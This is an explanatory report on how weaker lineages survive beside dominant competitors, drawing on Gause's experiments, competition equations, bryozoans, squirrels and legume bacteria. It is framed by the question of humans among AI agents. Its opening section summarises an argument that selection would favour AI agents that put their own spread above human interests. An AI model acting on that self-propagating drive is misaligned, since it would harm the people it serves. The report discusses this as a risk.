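# How weaker lineages survive beside dominant competitors, and what this suggests for humans among AI agents

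## When a stronger competitor drives out a weaker one

Competitive exclusion is the loss of one competitor when two depend on the same limiting resource in the same way. Ecologists have studied it for about a century, and it bears on whether a more capable competitor dooms a less capable one, both in ecology and well beyond it. Sometimes the weaker competitor does disappear, but many organisms that lose to a stronger rival have survived beside it, some for millions of years. In this report, a lineage is a line of descent whose members inherit traits from earlier members. A dominant lineage is one that can win direct contests or take most of a shared resource, and "dominant" does not mean better in any other sense.

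AI agents (programs that pursue goals with little supervision) may come to compete with humans, so people now ask whether humans could be driven out too. Hendrycks (2023) made the first prominent case for this worry in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. Hendrycks argued that because AI agents differ from one another, later ones inherit features from earlier ones, and some spread faster than others, natural selection will tend to favour agents that put their own spread ahead of human interests. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) repeats the argument and states that AIs "will simply be more fit than humans". Whether AI development counts as natural selection is debatable, but the worry requires little more than agents that multiply and use energy and land, as people do. A Scientific American opinion article, *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future*, is more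 optimistic, noting that bacteria survived after animals and plants evolved, some of them in new habitats such as animal guts. A mathematical model in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) includes a case in which AI and human populations both grow without limit, provided that the fastest-growing type of AI is at some point far enough from purely self-directed.

### Gause's experiments

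Much of the thinking about competitive exclusion goes back to test-tube experiments that Georgy Gause ran in Moscow and described in *The Struggle for Existence* (1934). Biologists had argued over this struggle since Darwin with very little experimental evidence, and Gause set out to observe a simple case from beginning to end. His best-known subjects were *Paramecium aurelia* and the larger *Paramecium caudatum*, single-celled pond organisms that eat bacteria.

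Gause put 20 *Paramecium* of one species, or 20 of each of two species, into five cubic centimetres of salt solution with a fixed dose of one kind of bacterium. The bacteria did not multiply in the solution, so the *Paramecium* had only the food Gause gave them. Every day he removed a tenth of each culture, then counted and discarded the organisms in it. He spun the rest in a centrifuge and replaced the old liquid with fresh solution and bacteria. The daily removal mattered because it acted as a steady death rate and freed a little food each day for whichever species could multiply first.

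Alone, each species multiplied quickly and then levelled off. Together, they both grew for about eight days, until their combined volume reached what the food could support. After that, *P. aurelia* increased and *P. caudatum* declined. Gause repeated the experiment in a more favourable solution with fewer bacteria, and there the food ran out by the fifth day. The tubes then held about 65 units of *P. aurelia* by volume and 25 of *P. caudatum*. A unit of *P. caudatum* ate the same amount as 1.64 units of *P. aurelia*, so the mixture was equivalent to 106 units of *P. aurelia*, close to the 105 that the species reached alone. With no spare food, one species could grow only if the other shrank, and *P. caudatum* eventually vanished. Gause also grew a third organism, *Stylonychia pustulata*, with each *Paramecium*, and it lost both times, so no pair in this set of experiments coexisted.

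Gause found pairs that did coexist in work he published a year later with *P. bursaria*. *The Principles of Biocoenology* describes a stable mixture of *P. bursaria* and *P. aurelia* in which *P. aurelia* fed more on bacteria floating in the upper liquid and *P. bursaria* fed more on yeast that had sunk to the bottom. Either species could live anywhere in the tube, but they did best in different parts of it. *P. caudatum* could also live with *P. bursaria*, and a Macmillan textbook figure, *Competitive Exclusion or Coexistence?*, shows it surviving in that pairing but dying out with *P. aurelia*.

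The sunken yeast may be only part of the explanation. *P. bursaria* carries green algae inside its cell, and the algae make sugars. *Ingredients for protist coexistence* reports an experiment that pitted *P. bursaria*, with and without its algae, against two other bacteria-eaters. The competitors coexisted when *P. bursaria* had its algae, but one drove out the other when it did not. Gause used different rivals, so the result does not settle what happened in his tubes, but it also suggests that *P. bursaria* can coexist with competitors when it has a source of food they do not share.

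It is unclear how far this result applies to a pond. Gause built his tubes to contain a single niche, meaning one way for a species to live, and he thought that nature contained many, with different winners in each. Most real habitats also have uneven space, time delays and seasons, which *Competitive exclusion and coexistence in a model with age-structured resource* (2026) lists among the complications modellers have since added to find out what weakens exclusion.

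### Capability, competitive ability and persistence

"Stronger" can mean several things that did not coincide in Gause's cultures. Capability is what a lineage can do by itself, such as how fast it multiplies or how much it can grow on a given ration. Competitive ability is how well it does against a particular rival, for a particular resource, under particular conditions. Persistence is a lineage's continued existence, regardless of its numbers, its freedom or the welfare of its members.

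Gause, Nastukova and Alpatov (1934), in *The influence of biologically conditioned media on the growth of a mixed population*, found that *P. caudatum* multiplied faster than *P. aurelia*, but *P. aurelia* tolerated accumulated waste better. The winner would then depend on whether speed or tolerance mattered more. *P. aurelia* had won in the earlier tubes partly because the bacterium Gause chose as food gave off waste that held *P. caudatum* back.

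A competitor's capability is also a poor guide to how much harm it does. Gause grew brewer's yeast with a second yeast, *Schizosaccharomyces kephir*. Without oxygen, the second yeast multiplied less than a third as fast as brewer's yeast and reached less than half the volume. Yet each unit of its volume limited further growth as much as three units of brewer's yeast did. It produced more than twice as much alcohol for its volume, and alcohol stopped both yeasts from growing.

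Even total dominance does not guarantee survival. In another series of experiments, Gause added *Didinium*, a predator that eats *Paramecium*. In clear liquid, *Didinium* ate all the *Paramecium* and then starved. When Gause left a layer of oatmeal sediment that *Paramecium* could enter but *Didinium* could not, the results varied from tube to tube, but in some the predators starved before eating all the prey, and the surviving *Paramecium* multiplied again. The sediment was a refuge, meaning a place or condition in which the dominant organism does poorly and the weaker one can hold on. Although this was predation rather than competition, the prey in those tubes survived without becoming any better at resisting the predator.

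### The competition equations

Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra put competition into mathematical form in the 1920s and early 1930s, and Gause tested their equations. (Gause and his colleague Witt developed them further, and *Modeling Income Distribution with the Gause-Witt Population Ecology System* (2025) prefers to name them accordingly.) With w for the weaker lineage and s for the stronger, they are:

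dN_w/dt = r_w N_w (K_w − N_w − a_ws N_s) / K_w

dN_s/dt = r_s N_s (K_s − N_s − a_sw N_w) / K_s

N_w and N_s are the current numbers of each lineage, t is time, and dN_w/dt and dN_s/dt are the rates at which those numbers change. The growth rates r_w and r_s are the rates of increase per individual without crowding. K_w and K_s are the carrying capacities, the numbers at which each lineage would settle if it lived alone. a_ws is the number of places for w that each individual of s takes up, and a_sw is the number of places for s that each individual of w takes up. If a_ws is 1, one more individual of s crowds w as much as one more individual of w would. If it is 0, s has no effect on w, and if it is negative, s helps w. Gause calculated a value near −1 for the effect of *P. aurelia* on *P. caudatum* in the first days of their shared tubes, before food ran short.

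The bracket in each equation is the number of places still vacant. Suppose that s has the habitat to itself and has settled at K_s, and that a few individuals of w arrive. The places open to them number K_w − a_ws K_s, and w can increase only if that figure is above zero. So the weaker lineage can invade when

a_ws < K_w / K_s

and the stronger can invade when a_sw < K_s / K_w. If both conditions hold, the two coexist. If only the condition for s holds, w disappears. If neither does, the winner is whichever starts with a large enough lead in numbers.

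In Gause's figures for the smaller ration, *P. caudatum* had a carrying capacity of 64 units of volume against 105 for *P. aurelia*, a ratio of 0.61. Calculated from the food eaten, each unit of *P. aurelia* also reduced the amount of *P. caudatum* the culture could support by 0.61 units. The two numbers must be equal when two species live on one food in the same way. Since neither species had an advantage by this comparison, the outcome depended on which one grew back faster after the daily removal of a tenth of the culture. On this medium that was *P. aurelia*, with a growth rate of 1.12 against 0.79.

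Now take a case where the weaker lineage does have a margin. Let K_s = 1,000, K_w = 500, a_ws = 0.4 and a_sw = 0.2. The ratio K_w/K_s is 0.5, and 0.4 is below it, so w can invade. Setting both rates of change to zero gives the numbers at which the two settle:

N_w = (K_w − a_ws K_s) / (1 − a_ws a_sw) = 100 / 0.92, or about 109

N_s = (K_s − a_sw K_w) / (1 − a_ws a_sw) = 900 / 0.92, or about 978

Next, let the carrying capacity of the stronger lineage rise while everything else stays as it was.

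| K_s | Highest a_ws that w can bear (K_w/K_s) | Actual a_ws | Strong | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 978 | 109 |
| 1,100 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 1,087 | 65 |
| 1,200 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 1,196 | 22 |
| 1,250 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1,250 | 0 |

A rise of a quarter in K_s is enough to eliminate the weaker lineage, even though its needs and the effect of each competitor on it are unchanged. At a K_s of 10,000, the weaker lineage could survive only if a_ws were no more than 0.05, and at a million, no more than 0.0005. If the stronger lineage's numbers keep growing, the weaker one can therefore survive only where their overlap is close to zero. The one exception in these equations is if K_w grows in proportion to K_s, since only their ratio matters, but the stronger lineage's success does not guarantee that.

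It seems fair to rely on the equations for the direction of an effect but to be wary of their exact numbers, including the ones in the table. With some oxygen in the yeast cultures, Gause measured the competition coefficients from the growth curves and separately from the alcohol, and both methods gave 1.25 for the effect of *Schizosaccharomyces* on brewer's yeast. Without oxygen they gave roughly 3.1 and 2.1, apparently because other waste products also had an effect. In the *Paramecium* tubes the coefficients drifted as the food ran down, and Gause trusted the equations to predict which species would die out but not how quickly. *gauseR* (Mühlbauer, Schulze and colleagues, 2020) released 42 datasets and software for fitting the equations to them, so anyone can check how well they fit.

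Chesson (2000), in *Mechanisms of maintenance of species diversity*, restated the problem as a balance between niche differences and fitness differences. Niche differences make each species limit its own growth more than its rival's, so whichever becomes rare tends to recover. Chesson calls mechanisms that produce this effect stabilizing. Fitness differences are average advantages of one species over the other, and they push towards exclusion. Equalizing mechanisms shrink these differences, but without some stabilization they can only slow the weaker species' exclusion. For the two equations above, ecologists usually measure niche overlap as √(a_ws × a_sw) and the stronger lineage's fitness advantage as (K_s/K_w) × √(a_ws/a_sw). The weaker lineage persists as long as that advantage is smaller than 1 divided by the overlap. In the worked example the overlap is 0.28 throughout, so the limit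 is 3.54. The advantage starts at 2.83 and reaches 3.54 when K_s reaches 1,250.

### Five ways to last

Weaker lineages have got round this condition by five mechanisms, and each changes a different part of the calculation.

- Niche partitioning is coexistence because competitors differ in the resources, places or times they use, which keeps a_ws small.
- Mutualism is a relationship between lineages from which both gain, so that more of the stronger partner means more room for the weaker one.
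- Commensalism is a relationship in which one lineage gains, often from what the other leaves behind, with little effect on the other.
- Endosymbiosis is a relationship in which one organism lives inside another's body or cells, so that its living space grows and shrinks with its host's numbers.
- Domestication is a relationship in which one species controls the reproduction of another and shapes it by choosing which individuals breed, so that the numbers of the weaker lineage depend on what the stronger one wants from it.

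## Dividing resources: bryozoans and red squirrels

Bryozoans are small colonial animals that filter food from water. Many marine species form crusts on rocks and shells, and when two crusts meet, one often grows over the other. For the past 100 million years, a group called the cheilostomes has won most of its contests with an older group, the cyclostomes, yet cyclostomes still live beside cheilostomes from the poles to the tropics. Red squirrels in Britain and Ireland have competed with the stronger North American grey squirrel for little more than a century, and greys have already replaced them across much of their former range.

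### Reading contests from fossils

A bryozoan colony starts when a larva settles on a hard surface and buds off zooids, the tiny connected animals that make up the colony. When one colony grows over another, the zooids underneath generally die. Both colonies' skeletons often fossilize in place, so the result of the contest can remain visible for millions of years. Few other fossils record competition so directly.

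In *Interspecific interactions through 2 million years*, Liow, Di Martino and colleagues (2016) scored 7,088 contests among cheilostome bryozoans on shells from New Zealand. They counted a win when the growing edge of one colony covered the openings of the other's zooids, and a stand-off when two colonies met and both stopped growing. A colony can also spread over a neighbour that is already dead, which looks the same as a win. But a stand-off requires both colonies to be alive, and stand-offs made up about a fifth of the contests between members of the same species. Liow and colleagues took this to suggest that most of the colonies had lived at the same time.

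The main record of contests between the two groups is McKinney's (1995) compilation in *One hundred million years of competitive interactions between bryozoan clades*. Cheilostomes overgrew cyclostomes in about 66% of encounters, with no upward or downward trend over the period. The 24 values behind that average range from 55% to 75% (Barnes 2002, *Clade Perseverance From Mesozoic to Present*).

Cheilostomes have several physical advantages over cyclostomes. McKinney (1993), in *A faster paced world?*, found that their zooids have larger mouths and drive faster feeding currents, which may explain why the colonies seem to grow faster. A cheilostome colony also expels used water around its edge, and a cyclostome colony draws water in around its own, so a cyclostome may take in a cheilostome neighbour's waste.

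Contests between living colonies are much less predictable. Barnes and Dick (2000), in *Overgrowth Competition Between Clades*, recorded 2,693 of them, mainly on rocks at Kodiak Island in Alaska. Cyclostomes won slightly more often than cheilostomes there, contrary to all earlier quantitative studies. Barnes later found that cyclostomes won 44% of their contests with cheilostomes at Lough Hyne, a sheltered sea inlet in Ireland, but only 10% at Signy Island in the Antarctic. The fossil average may hide similar variation, because fossils form mostly in calm seas at middle latitudes. At 68° south, bryozoan skeletons last four years at most before ice and waves destroy them.

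### Did cheilostomes cause the cyclostomes' decline?

Cyclostomes were the dominant bryozoans for about 100 million years, until cheilostomes diversified rapidly in the Late Cretaceous. Cheilostomes also win most contests between the two groups, so they may have displaced the cyclostomes. Sepkoski, McKinney and Lidgard (2000) used a pair of coupled logistic equations to test whether this was possible in *Competitive displacement among post-Paleozoic cyclostome and cheilostome bryozoans*. The equations resemble those for two competing populations, but they track each group's diversity instead of its number of individuals. New kinds of bryozoan take the place of births, extinctions take the place of deaths, and greater diversity in one group slows the other's diversification.

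The model matched the fossil record once it included a mass extinction similar in timing and size to the one that ended the Cretaceous, 66 million years ago. It also suggests why cyclostomes survive. Their own rate of extinction was rather low, so the model predicted that they would lose diversity only slowly, even as better competitors spread into their environment.

Lidgard, one of the three authors, soon expressed doubts about this kind of argument. *Beyond Competition* (Lidgard 2002) reviewed 30 published cases in which one large fossil group had supposedly displaced another. Most of the studies had not shown that the two groups lived in the same way, and most had attributed the loser's decline to extinction without checking whether that group had simply stopped producing new forms. Lidgard thought coupled logistic models were promising but immature, because researchers can rarely measure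 the rates they need and the models assume an equilibrium that real communities may never reach.

Lidgard, Di Martino and colleagues (2021) later ran a much larger test in *When fossil clades 'compete'*, using 40,190 fossil occurrences from the past 150 million years. At sites where both groups occurred, the average share of species that were cheilostomes passed half between about 85 and 75 million years ago. Worldwide, cheilostomes overtook cyclostomes in number of genera between about 77 and 69 million years ago. To allow for gaps in the record, the team borrowed a method that ecologists use to count wild animals by catching, marking and recapturing them. Genera that appear in one period, go missing in the next and then reappear help to estimate how often collectors miss genera that were alive.

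The team then tested for Granger causality, meaning whether the past of one series helps to predict another. If cheilostomes had simply displaced cyclostomes, bursts of new cheilostome genera should have preceded a fall in new cyclostome genera or a rise in cyclostome extinctions. In both comparisons, a model with no link fitted the data best. The share of cheilostome species at local sites did not predict any of the worldwide rates either.

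The best-supported link was between the two groups' extinction rates, and it ran in both directions. The data gave it moderate support, favouring it over no link by a factor of 3.9. High extinction in one group tended to predict high extinction in the other, which is hard to reconcile with one group gaining from the other's losses. There was also slight evidence, by a factor of only 1.3, that cheilostome extinctions made room for new cyclostome genera, as expected under competition. Lidgard and colleagues call the evidence for feedback between the groups "compelling", which seems too strong because the uncertainty range for each of these effects included zero.

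The 2000 and 2021 papers conflict less than they appear to. The 2000 paper showed that competition, with help from a mass extinction, could have produced the observed history. The 2021 paper did not find the pattern that a simple version of that account predicts, but its analysis had no counts of overgrowth to include and only 33 time intervals, so it could have missed a modest effect of competition. Both are compatible with the main point here, that a group can lose most direct contests for 100 million years without disappearing.

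### How cyclostomes hold on

Timing is part of how cyclostomes survive beside cheilostomes. Barnes fixed slate panels to the seabed at Lough Hyne and Signy Island and counted the colonies that settled on them over about four years at each site. The two groups settled in similar numbers but at different times. At Lough Hyne, cyclostome settlement peaked in May and cheilostome settlement in July. Over the winter, cyclostomes rose from about 20% to about 70% of the species settling there. A cyclostome embryo divides repeatedly into many identical embryos, which may help by producing large numbers of larvae early in the season.

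An early start gives cyclostomes first use of any bare surface and an extra month or so of growth before most cheilostomes arrive. This advantage is temporary. On the deeper panels at Lough Hyne, cyclostomes took most of the space at first, but cheilostomes, worms and sponges replaced them in turn. An early start can still be enough for cyclostomes to survive if waves, ice or the death of other animals keep exposing new surfaces.

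Cyclostomes are also better at avoiding losses than at winning. In the Alaskan contests, the cyclostome *Patinella* won few encounters but lost fewer than almost any other bryozoan, because most ended in a tie. Such ties can last for years in the far south. Barnes suggests that a cyclostome only has to hold off its neighbour until it releases its larvae. After that, the result may hardly matter, because sponges and sea squirts often overgrow both colonies.

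A third possibility is that cyclostomes do better in rough or frequently disturbed places, where colonies meet less often. The evidence is mixed. At Lough Hyne, cyclostomes lost somewhat fewer contests where currents were faster, but they did worst at Signy Island, where ice regularly scours the rock. Barnes also cites unpublished Adriatic data showing fewer cyclostomes at sites with more water movement.

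These differences are more in when and where the animals settle than in what they eat, since both groups filter particles from the same water. They still count as niche partitioning, and they would keep the effect of cheilostomes on cyclostomes below the level that leads to exclusion. It also helps that overgrowth is only one influence on a bryozoan's numbers. Among the New Zealand cheilostomes, Liow and colleagues found no correlation between how often a species won and how many colonies it had, although their colony counts were only a rough guide to abundance.

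### How grey squirrels replaced red squirrels

People released grey squirrels in Britain and Ireland several times around the start of the twentieth century. According to *Restoring vertebrate predator populations can provide landscape-scale biological control* (2022), the greys then spread at 0.1 to 13 kilometres a year. Red squirrels now live mainly in Scotland, Ireland and north-west England, with a few populations elsewhere. *Novel Host-Related Virulence Factors Are Encoded by Squirrelpox Virus* (2014) gives an estimate of about 160,000 reds in the United Kingdom, three quarters of them in Scotland.

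Red and grey squirrels compete for food and habitat, and greys have the advantage in broadleaf woodland. They digest acorns better than reds and can live there at more than 100 animals per square kilometre. Greys can therefore replace reds through competition for food alone, but squirrelpox makes this happen much faster. The virus rarely harms greys, but it causes ulcers around the eyes and mouth in reds and almost always kills them. *Squirrelpox Virus* describes surveys that found antibodies in many healthy greys but in no healthy reds, so greys, unlike reds, seem to survive infection and carry the virus.

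Epidemiological models suggest that greys carrying squirrelpox replace reds up to 25 times faster than greys without it, although Chantrey, Dale and colleagues (2014) pointed out in *European red squirrel population dynamics driven by squirrelpox* that much of the earlier evidence for the virus's role in the reds' decline was indirect. Still, the disease makes each grey far more harmful to reds than its food consumption alone would, much as alcohol made one of Gause's yeasts more harmful than its growth rate alone would have. Dividing the food supply would therefore do little to protect reds from infected greys.

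### Conifers and islands

Red squirrels have survived best where greys do badly or cannot go. The main refuge where greys do badly is conifer forest, whose small seeds suit the lighter red squirrel and give greys much less of an advantage than acorns do. *Habitat mediates coevolved but not novel species interactions* (Twining, Sutherland and colleagues, 2022) reports results from camera traps that volunteers set up at 712 sites in Northern Ireland between 2015 and 2020. For each standard deviation of extra conifer cover, the odds that red squirrels were present rose by about 65%, and the odds for greys fell by about 43%.

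Conifers are only a partial refuge, since greys can reach densities of more than 50 per square kilometre in them. Water is a more reliable barrier. In southern England, reds survive only on the Isle of Wight and on Brownsea and Furzey islands. *Conservation of genetic uniqueness in remaining populations of red squirrels* found low genetic diversity in these three populations, but also four genetic variants that were absent from the rest of a large European sample. Isolation has preserved these variants, though small populations with little variation tend to be more vulnerable to disease and chance events.

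People created some refuges. Conservationists eradicated the greys on Anglesey, a large island off north Wales, and *Reinstating trophic cascades as an applied conservation tool to protect forest ecosystems* reports that the native reds then recovered completely. On the mainland nearby, reds persisted in coastal woods alongside greys that people kept scarce by culling. Disease still reached these reds, and Shuttleworth, Everest and colleagues (2022) studied the outbreaks in *An Opportunistic Assessment of the Impact of Squirrelpox Disease Outbreaks*.

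### A predator that checks the greys

Pine martens are tree-climbing predators that weigh one to two kilograms and eat both red and grey squirrels. Persecution had reduced them to the west of Ireland and the north of Scotland by the twentieth century, but they have been recovering under legal protection. In *Population crash in an invasive species following the recovery of a native predator*, Sheehy and Lawton (2014) found unusually few grey squirrels and recovering reds in parts of the Irish midlands where martens had returned. They confirmed the pattern by live trapping squirrels, and described it as the first evidence of a regional crash in the grey population.

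Their evidence consisted of correlations between pairs of species and lacked good estimates of marten density. Sheehy, Sutherland and colleagues (2018), in *The enemy of my enemy is my friend*, addressed this in three parts of Scotland. Martens had been back in the Highlands for more than 45 years, in central Scotland for 8 to 14 years and in the Borders for less than 5. The team placed baited boxes at 223 sites, with sticky strips to collect hair from visiting animals. They identified 42 martens from DNA in the hair and used the animals' movements to estimate how heavily martens used each patch of woodland.

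For each one-unit rise in exposure to martens, the odds that greys occupied a site in the Borders fell by about 62%. The fall looked steeper in central Scotland, though the size of that difference was uncertain. For reds, the odds more than doubled. Culling is unlikely to explain the result, since people removed an average of only 14 greys a year in the central region and 252 in the Borders, a small fraction of the likely population. The benefit to reds appears to depend on there being greys for martens to suppress. No greys lived in the Highland study area, and the researchers thought the positive result for reds came mostly from the other two regions.

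Pine martens harm greys more than reds, partly because greys do not avoid them. In an Irish study cited by Sheehy and colleagues, 15.6% of marten droppings contained grey squirrel and 2.5% contained red. *Native and invasive squirrels show different behavioural responses* (Twining, Montgomery and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which researchers added marten scent to feeders. Reds, which evolved alongside pine martens, visited the feeders less often and became more watchful. Greys have no such evolutionary history with martens and did not change their behaviour.

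The Northern Irish camera survey followed all three species as martens spread. These are its estimates of the probability that each species occupied a given site, with standard errors:

| Species | 2015 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Pine marten | 27% (± 9) | 53% (± 11) |
| Red squirrel | 27% (± 7) | 38% (± 5) |
| Grey squirrel | 23% (± 6) | 11% (± 4) |

The increase for reds was not large compared with its margin of error, but the relationships between the species were clearer. With the third species held constant, the odds of finding greys were about a tenth as high where martens were present. The odds of finding reds were about a fifth as high where greys were present, and about 2.6 times as high where martens were present. The last figure is a little puzzling if martens help reds only by removing greys, because the model already accounted for whether greys were at the site. Greys may have vanished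 from some of these woods before the survey began, or martens and reds may simply have been recovering in the same places.

Habitat changed the effect of martens on reds but not their effect on greys. The association between martens and reds was positive in broadleaf woodland and weakened as conifer plantations covered more of the land. Based on the published figures, it would disappear at around 1.6 standard deviations above average conifer cover and become negative beyond that. This is probably because reds in conifer plantations already had few greys to compete with, so martens increased predation on them without reducing competition much. The statistical support for this reversal is reasonable but not overwhelming, as models that included it received about 80% of the total weight.

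If the finding is right, the two protections can work against each other. Some conservation plans recommend planting conifers to give reds an advantage over greys, but this could leave reds worse off in woods with martens. Twining and colleagues instead recommend native broadleaf woodland and further recovery of the martens.

Martens have not removed greys everywhere. Flaherty and Lawton (2019), in *The regional demise of a non-native invasive species*, found that the area greys had lost in Ireland overlapped with the marten's core range, but the woods there were also more fragmented, which may have contributed. A survey for Ireland's National Parks and Wildlife Service recorded greys retreating from several midland counties while still spreading in the north-west, south-west and south-east. Twining, Montgomery and Tosh (2021), in *Declining invasive grey squirrel populations may persist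 in refugia*, expect greys to survive in towns, which would give the stronger competitor a refuge too. They urge controlling these urban greys soon, partly because the survivors could produce squirrels that are better at avoiding martens.

### Two kinds of persistence

Cyclostomes survived without anyone's help. Their early settlement, frequent ties in contests over space and low extinction rate are their own traits, and have lasted through a mass extinction and the rise of a more diverse competitor. Their losses were also limited. Cheilostomes failed to overgrow them in about a third of encounters, and when cyclostomes lost a patch of rock, other larvae could still settle elsewhere.

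Red squirrels have had far less time to adjust, and in Britain and Ireland they depend on things they do not control: forests that greys use poorly, water that greys have not crossed, martens that catch more greys than reds, and people who protect the martens and cull the greys. These studies give no evidence that red squirrels have become better at competing with greys or surviving squirrelpox. If the culling stopped or people began killing martens again, greys could retake much of the ground they have lost.

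## Being useful: legume bacteria and honeyguides

Red squirrels rely on people who get little from them in return. A weaker lineage might be safer if the stronger one gained something from having it around. In the competition equations, a_sw, the effect of the weaker lineage on the stronger, would then be negative. If the stronger lineage also supported the weaker one, a_ws would be negative too. But the protection could disappear if the stronger lineage found another source of what the weaker one supplies.

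Rhizobia are soil bacteria that supply nitrogen to legumes, the plant family of peas, beans and clover. The greater honeyguide is a wild African bird that leads people to bees' nests and eats the wax. In both cases the partner has most of the control, though the two don't compete for food as Gause's *Paramecium* did. A legume regulates the food and oxygen that reach the bacteria in its roots, and people have the fire and axes used to open the nests.

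### Sugar for nitrogen

Most of the air is nitrogen gas, which plants cannot use directly. Soil bacteria called rhizobia can convert it into ammonia, which plants can use, through a process called nitrogen fixation. The bacteria enter a legume's roots, and the plant grows small lumps called nodules around them. The plant feeds them carbon compounds made from its sugars, and they supply ammonia in return. *Resource allocation to pea plant nodules impacted by nitrogen fixation potential* explains that bacteria can multiply to high densities in a nodule before it dies and releases them into the soil. A strain therefore gains a great deal by getting into a nodule.

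Fixing nitrogen takes energy that a bacterium could otherwise spend on reproducing. *Policing the legume-Rhizobium symbiosis* gives two reasons why strains that fix little could succeed. Legumes pick up their bacteria from the soil instead of inheriting them from a parent plant, and they usually host several strains at once. A strain that takes sugar and fixes little nitrogen can live on a plant that other strains keep healthy. Its descendants will probably infect different plants, so they are unlikely to suffer if it weakens its host. Natural selection should therefore favour strains that fix less and less, and strains that fix little or no nitrogen are common in some soils.

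*Determinants of Host Range Specificity in Legume-Rhizobia Symbiosis* distinguishes two ways a plant could respond to bacteria that contribute too little. It could form nodules mainly with preferred strains, which is called partner choice, or it could withdraw benefits from unhelpful partners after the partnership has begun, which is called sanctions. Legumes and rhizobia exchange chemical signals that keep out incompatible bacteria, but these signals do not reliably keep out compatible bacteria that fix no nitrogen. Partner choice alone is therefore unlikely to protect the plant from unhelpful partners.

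### Testing for sanctions

Toby Kiers and three colleagues tested for sanctions in soybeans in 2003. They used a single strain of bacteria, rather than comparing a good strain with a bad one, so that no other difference between strains could explain the result. They stopped some of the bacteria from fixing nitrogen by replacing the air around the nodules with a mixture of argon and oxygen containing only about 0.03% nitrogen, which cut fixation to an estimated 1% of its normal rate.

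They did this to whole plants, to half of a plant's root system and to single nodules. Without sanctions, the bacteria that were not fixing nitrogen should have reproduced more, since they had energy to spare. In all three experiments they reproduced less, by about 50% overall. Fewer of them reached the surrounding sand or water, and they survived less well over the following five months in sand.

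When one plant had both kinds of nodule, the nodules that fixed nitrogen grew heavier than those that did not. The plant seems to control the nodules mainly through oxygen. Within two days, the nodules that were not fixing nitrogen had become less permeable to oxygen and held less of it, while their sugar supply did not seem to have fallen enough to limit the bacteria. Kiers and colleagues also considered whether these bacteria were short of nitrogen, but calculated that even 1% of normal fixation would have provided enough for them to quadruple in number during the ten-day single-nodule experiment.

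Later work supports the idea that the plant responds actively. In *Inhibition of rhizobial cheaters by the host Medicago truncatula*, Chen, Raisin and colleagues (2025) imitated bacterial cheating in a relative of alfalfa by using argon, nitrogen fertilizer, and mutant bacteria that could not fix nitrogen. The plant shut down symbiotic functions and turned on its defences.

Sanctions are fairly imprecise, however. Each soybean nodule in the 2003 experiments held one strain, and a poor strain that shared a nodule with a good one might escape punishment. *Pea plants conditionally sanction less effectively fixing rhizobia* reports that peas sanction whole nodules instead of single bacterial cells, and only under some conditions. This may help explain why poor strains survive despite sanctions.

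### When the plant has another source of nitrogen

Sanctions stop less useful bacteria from displacing useful ones, but they offer no protection if the plant no longer needs nitrogen from bacteria. Researchers have studied that situation at the Kellogg Biological Station in Michigan, where some plots have received nitrogen fertilizer since 1989 and neighbouring plots have received none.

For *Long‐term nitrogen addition causes the evolution of less‐cooperative mutualists* (2015), Weese, Heath and colleagues isolated rhizobia from plots that had been fertilized for 22 years and from unfertilized plots, then grew legumes with them. Plants that received bacteria from the fertilized plots produced 17–30% less biomass and contained less chlorophyll. The bacteria had evolved to be less useful, probably because a fertilized plant gains less from a good strain, so good strains lose some of their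 advantage over poor ones.

In *Concurrent ecological and evolutionary processes contribute to mutualism breakdown*, Bedwell, Lakis and colleagues (2026) returned to the experiment after 33 years. They took 48 soil cores, added a little of the soil to pots of young clover, and gave the clover no other nitrogen. After eight weeks, plants with soil from fertilized plots had grown 55% less above ground.

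Two changes in the bacteria seem to account for the difference. Clover's usual partner had become about three times rarer in the fertilized soil, so fewer plants formed nodules. The bacteria that did form nodules were also worse partners. Rhizobia carry many of the genes for the partnership on small loops of DNA called plasmids, and one that researchers had already linked to poor performance was more than 28 times as common in nodules from fertilized soil. Bedwell and colleagues attribute roughly half of the lost growth to each change, but the split is quite uncertain. Their estimated effect of the partner's rarity was larger, at 0.44 standard deviations of plant growth against 0.25 for the plasmid, but they could not distinguish the two statistically, and the evidence for the plasmid's effect in the same model was borderline.

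It is also unclear how fertilizer caused these changes. Extra nitrogen helps other plants grow, and they shade the legumes and reduce their numbers. The shortage of light or legumes could have changed the bacteria even if nitrogen had no direct effect on them. GEMS's *Untangling multiple ecological drivers of rhizobium evolution under nitrogen enrichment* describes an experiment to separate these effects. Researchers also don't know whether the bacteria would become useful again if the fertilizer stopped.

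Still, the Michigan results fit a wider pattern. In *Nutrient loading alters the performance of key nutrient exchange mutualisms*, Shantz, Lemoine and Burkepile (2016) combined the results of many experiments on trading partnerships between a plant or alga and an organism that cannot photosynthesize, such as a fungus or a coral. Almost everywhere, on land and in the sea, added nutrients benefited the plant or alga at its partner's expense.

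Even so, the Michigan rhizobia do not appear to be dying out. Clover's usual partner was still present in 93% of all the samples Bedwell and colleagues sequenced, and its broader group was no less common in fertilized soil than in unfertilized soil. The team identified 172 types of rhizobia and close relatives, and 73% of these never appeared in a nodule. Many of these bacteria can evidently live in soil without a legume. Those that depend more on nodules have lost ground but have not disappeared.

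### Plants that abandoned their fungi

Thirty-three years is a short time in evolution. Most land plants have a much older partnership with arbuscular mycorrhizal fungi, which grow into their roots and spread fine threads through the soil. The fungi give the plant phosphorus and other nutrients, and the plant gives them carbon in return.

Werner, Cornelissen and colleagues (2018), in *Symbiont switching and alternative resource acquisition strategies drive mutualism breakdown*, estimated that seed plant lineages had completely lost these fungi about 25 times. They collected records for 3,736 species, placed the species on an evolutionary tree and used statistical models to reconstruct which ancestors had the fungi. The common ancestor of seed plants almost certainly did, and most of its descendants have kept them for more than 350 million years.

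The plants that lost the fungi had generally found another way to get nutrients. Some had switched partners:

- Pines took up a different type of root fungus more than 200 million years ago.
- Orchids and heathers each have their own types of fungus.
- Other plants formed partnerships with nitrogen-fixing bacteria.

Other plants had stopped needing a partner for this. Some catch insects, some take nutrients from other plants, and some grow dense clusters of fine roots that extract phosphorus from very poor soil.

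Werner and colleagues tested whether the loss of the fungi was linked to the presence of a replacement. A model with this link fitted far better than one in which the two evolved independently, even when the team assumed that a quarter of the records were wrong. Some plants have neither the fungi nor a known replacement, but all of these cases arose within the last 30 million years. Such plants may tend to die out or regain the fungi, or some may have undiscovered partners.

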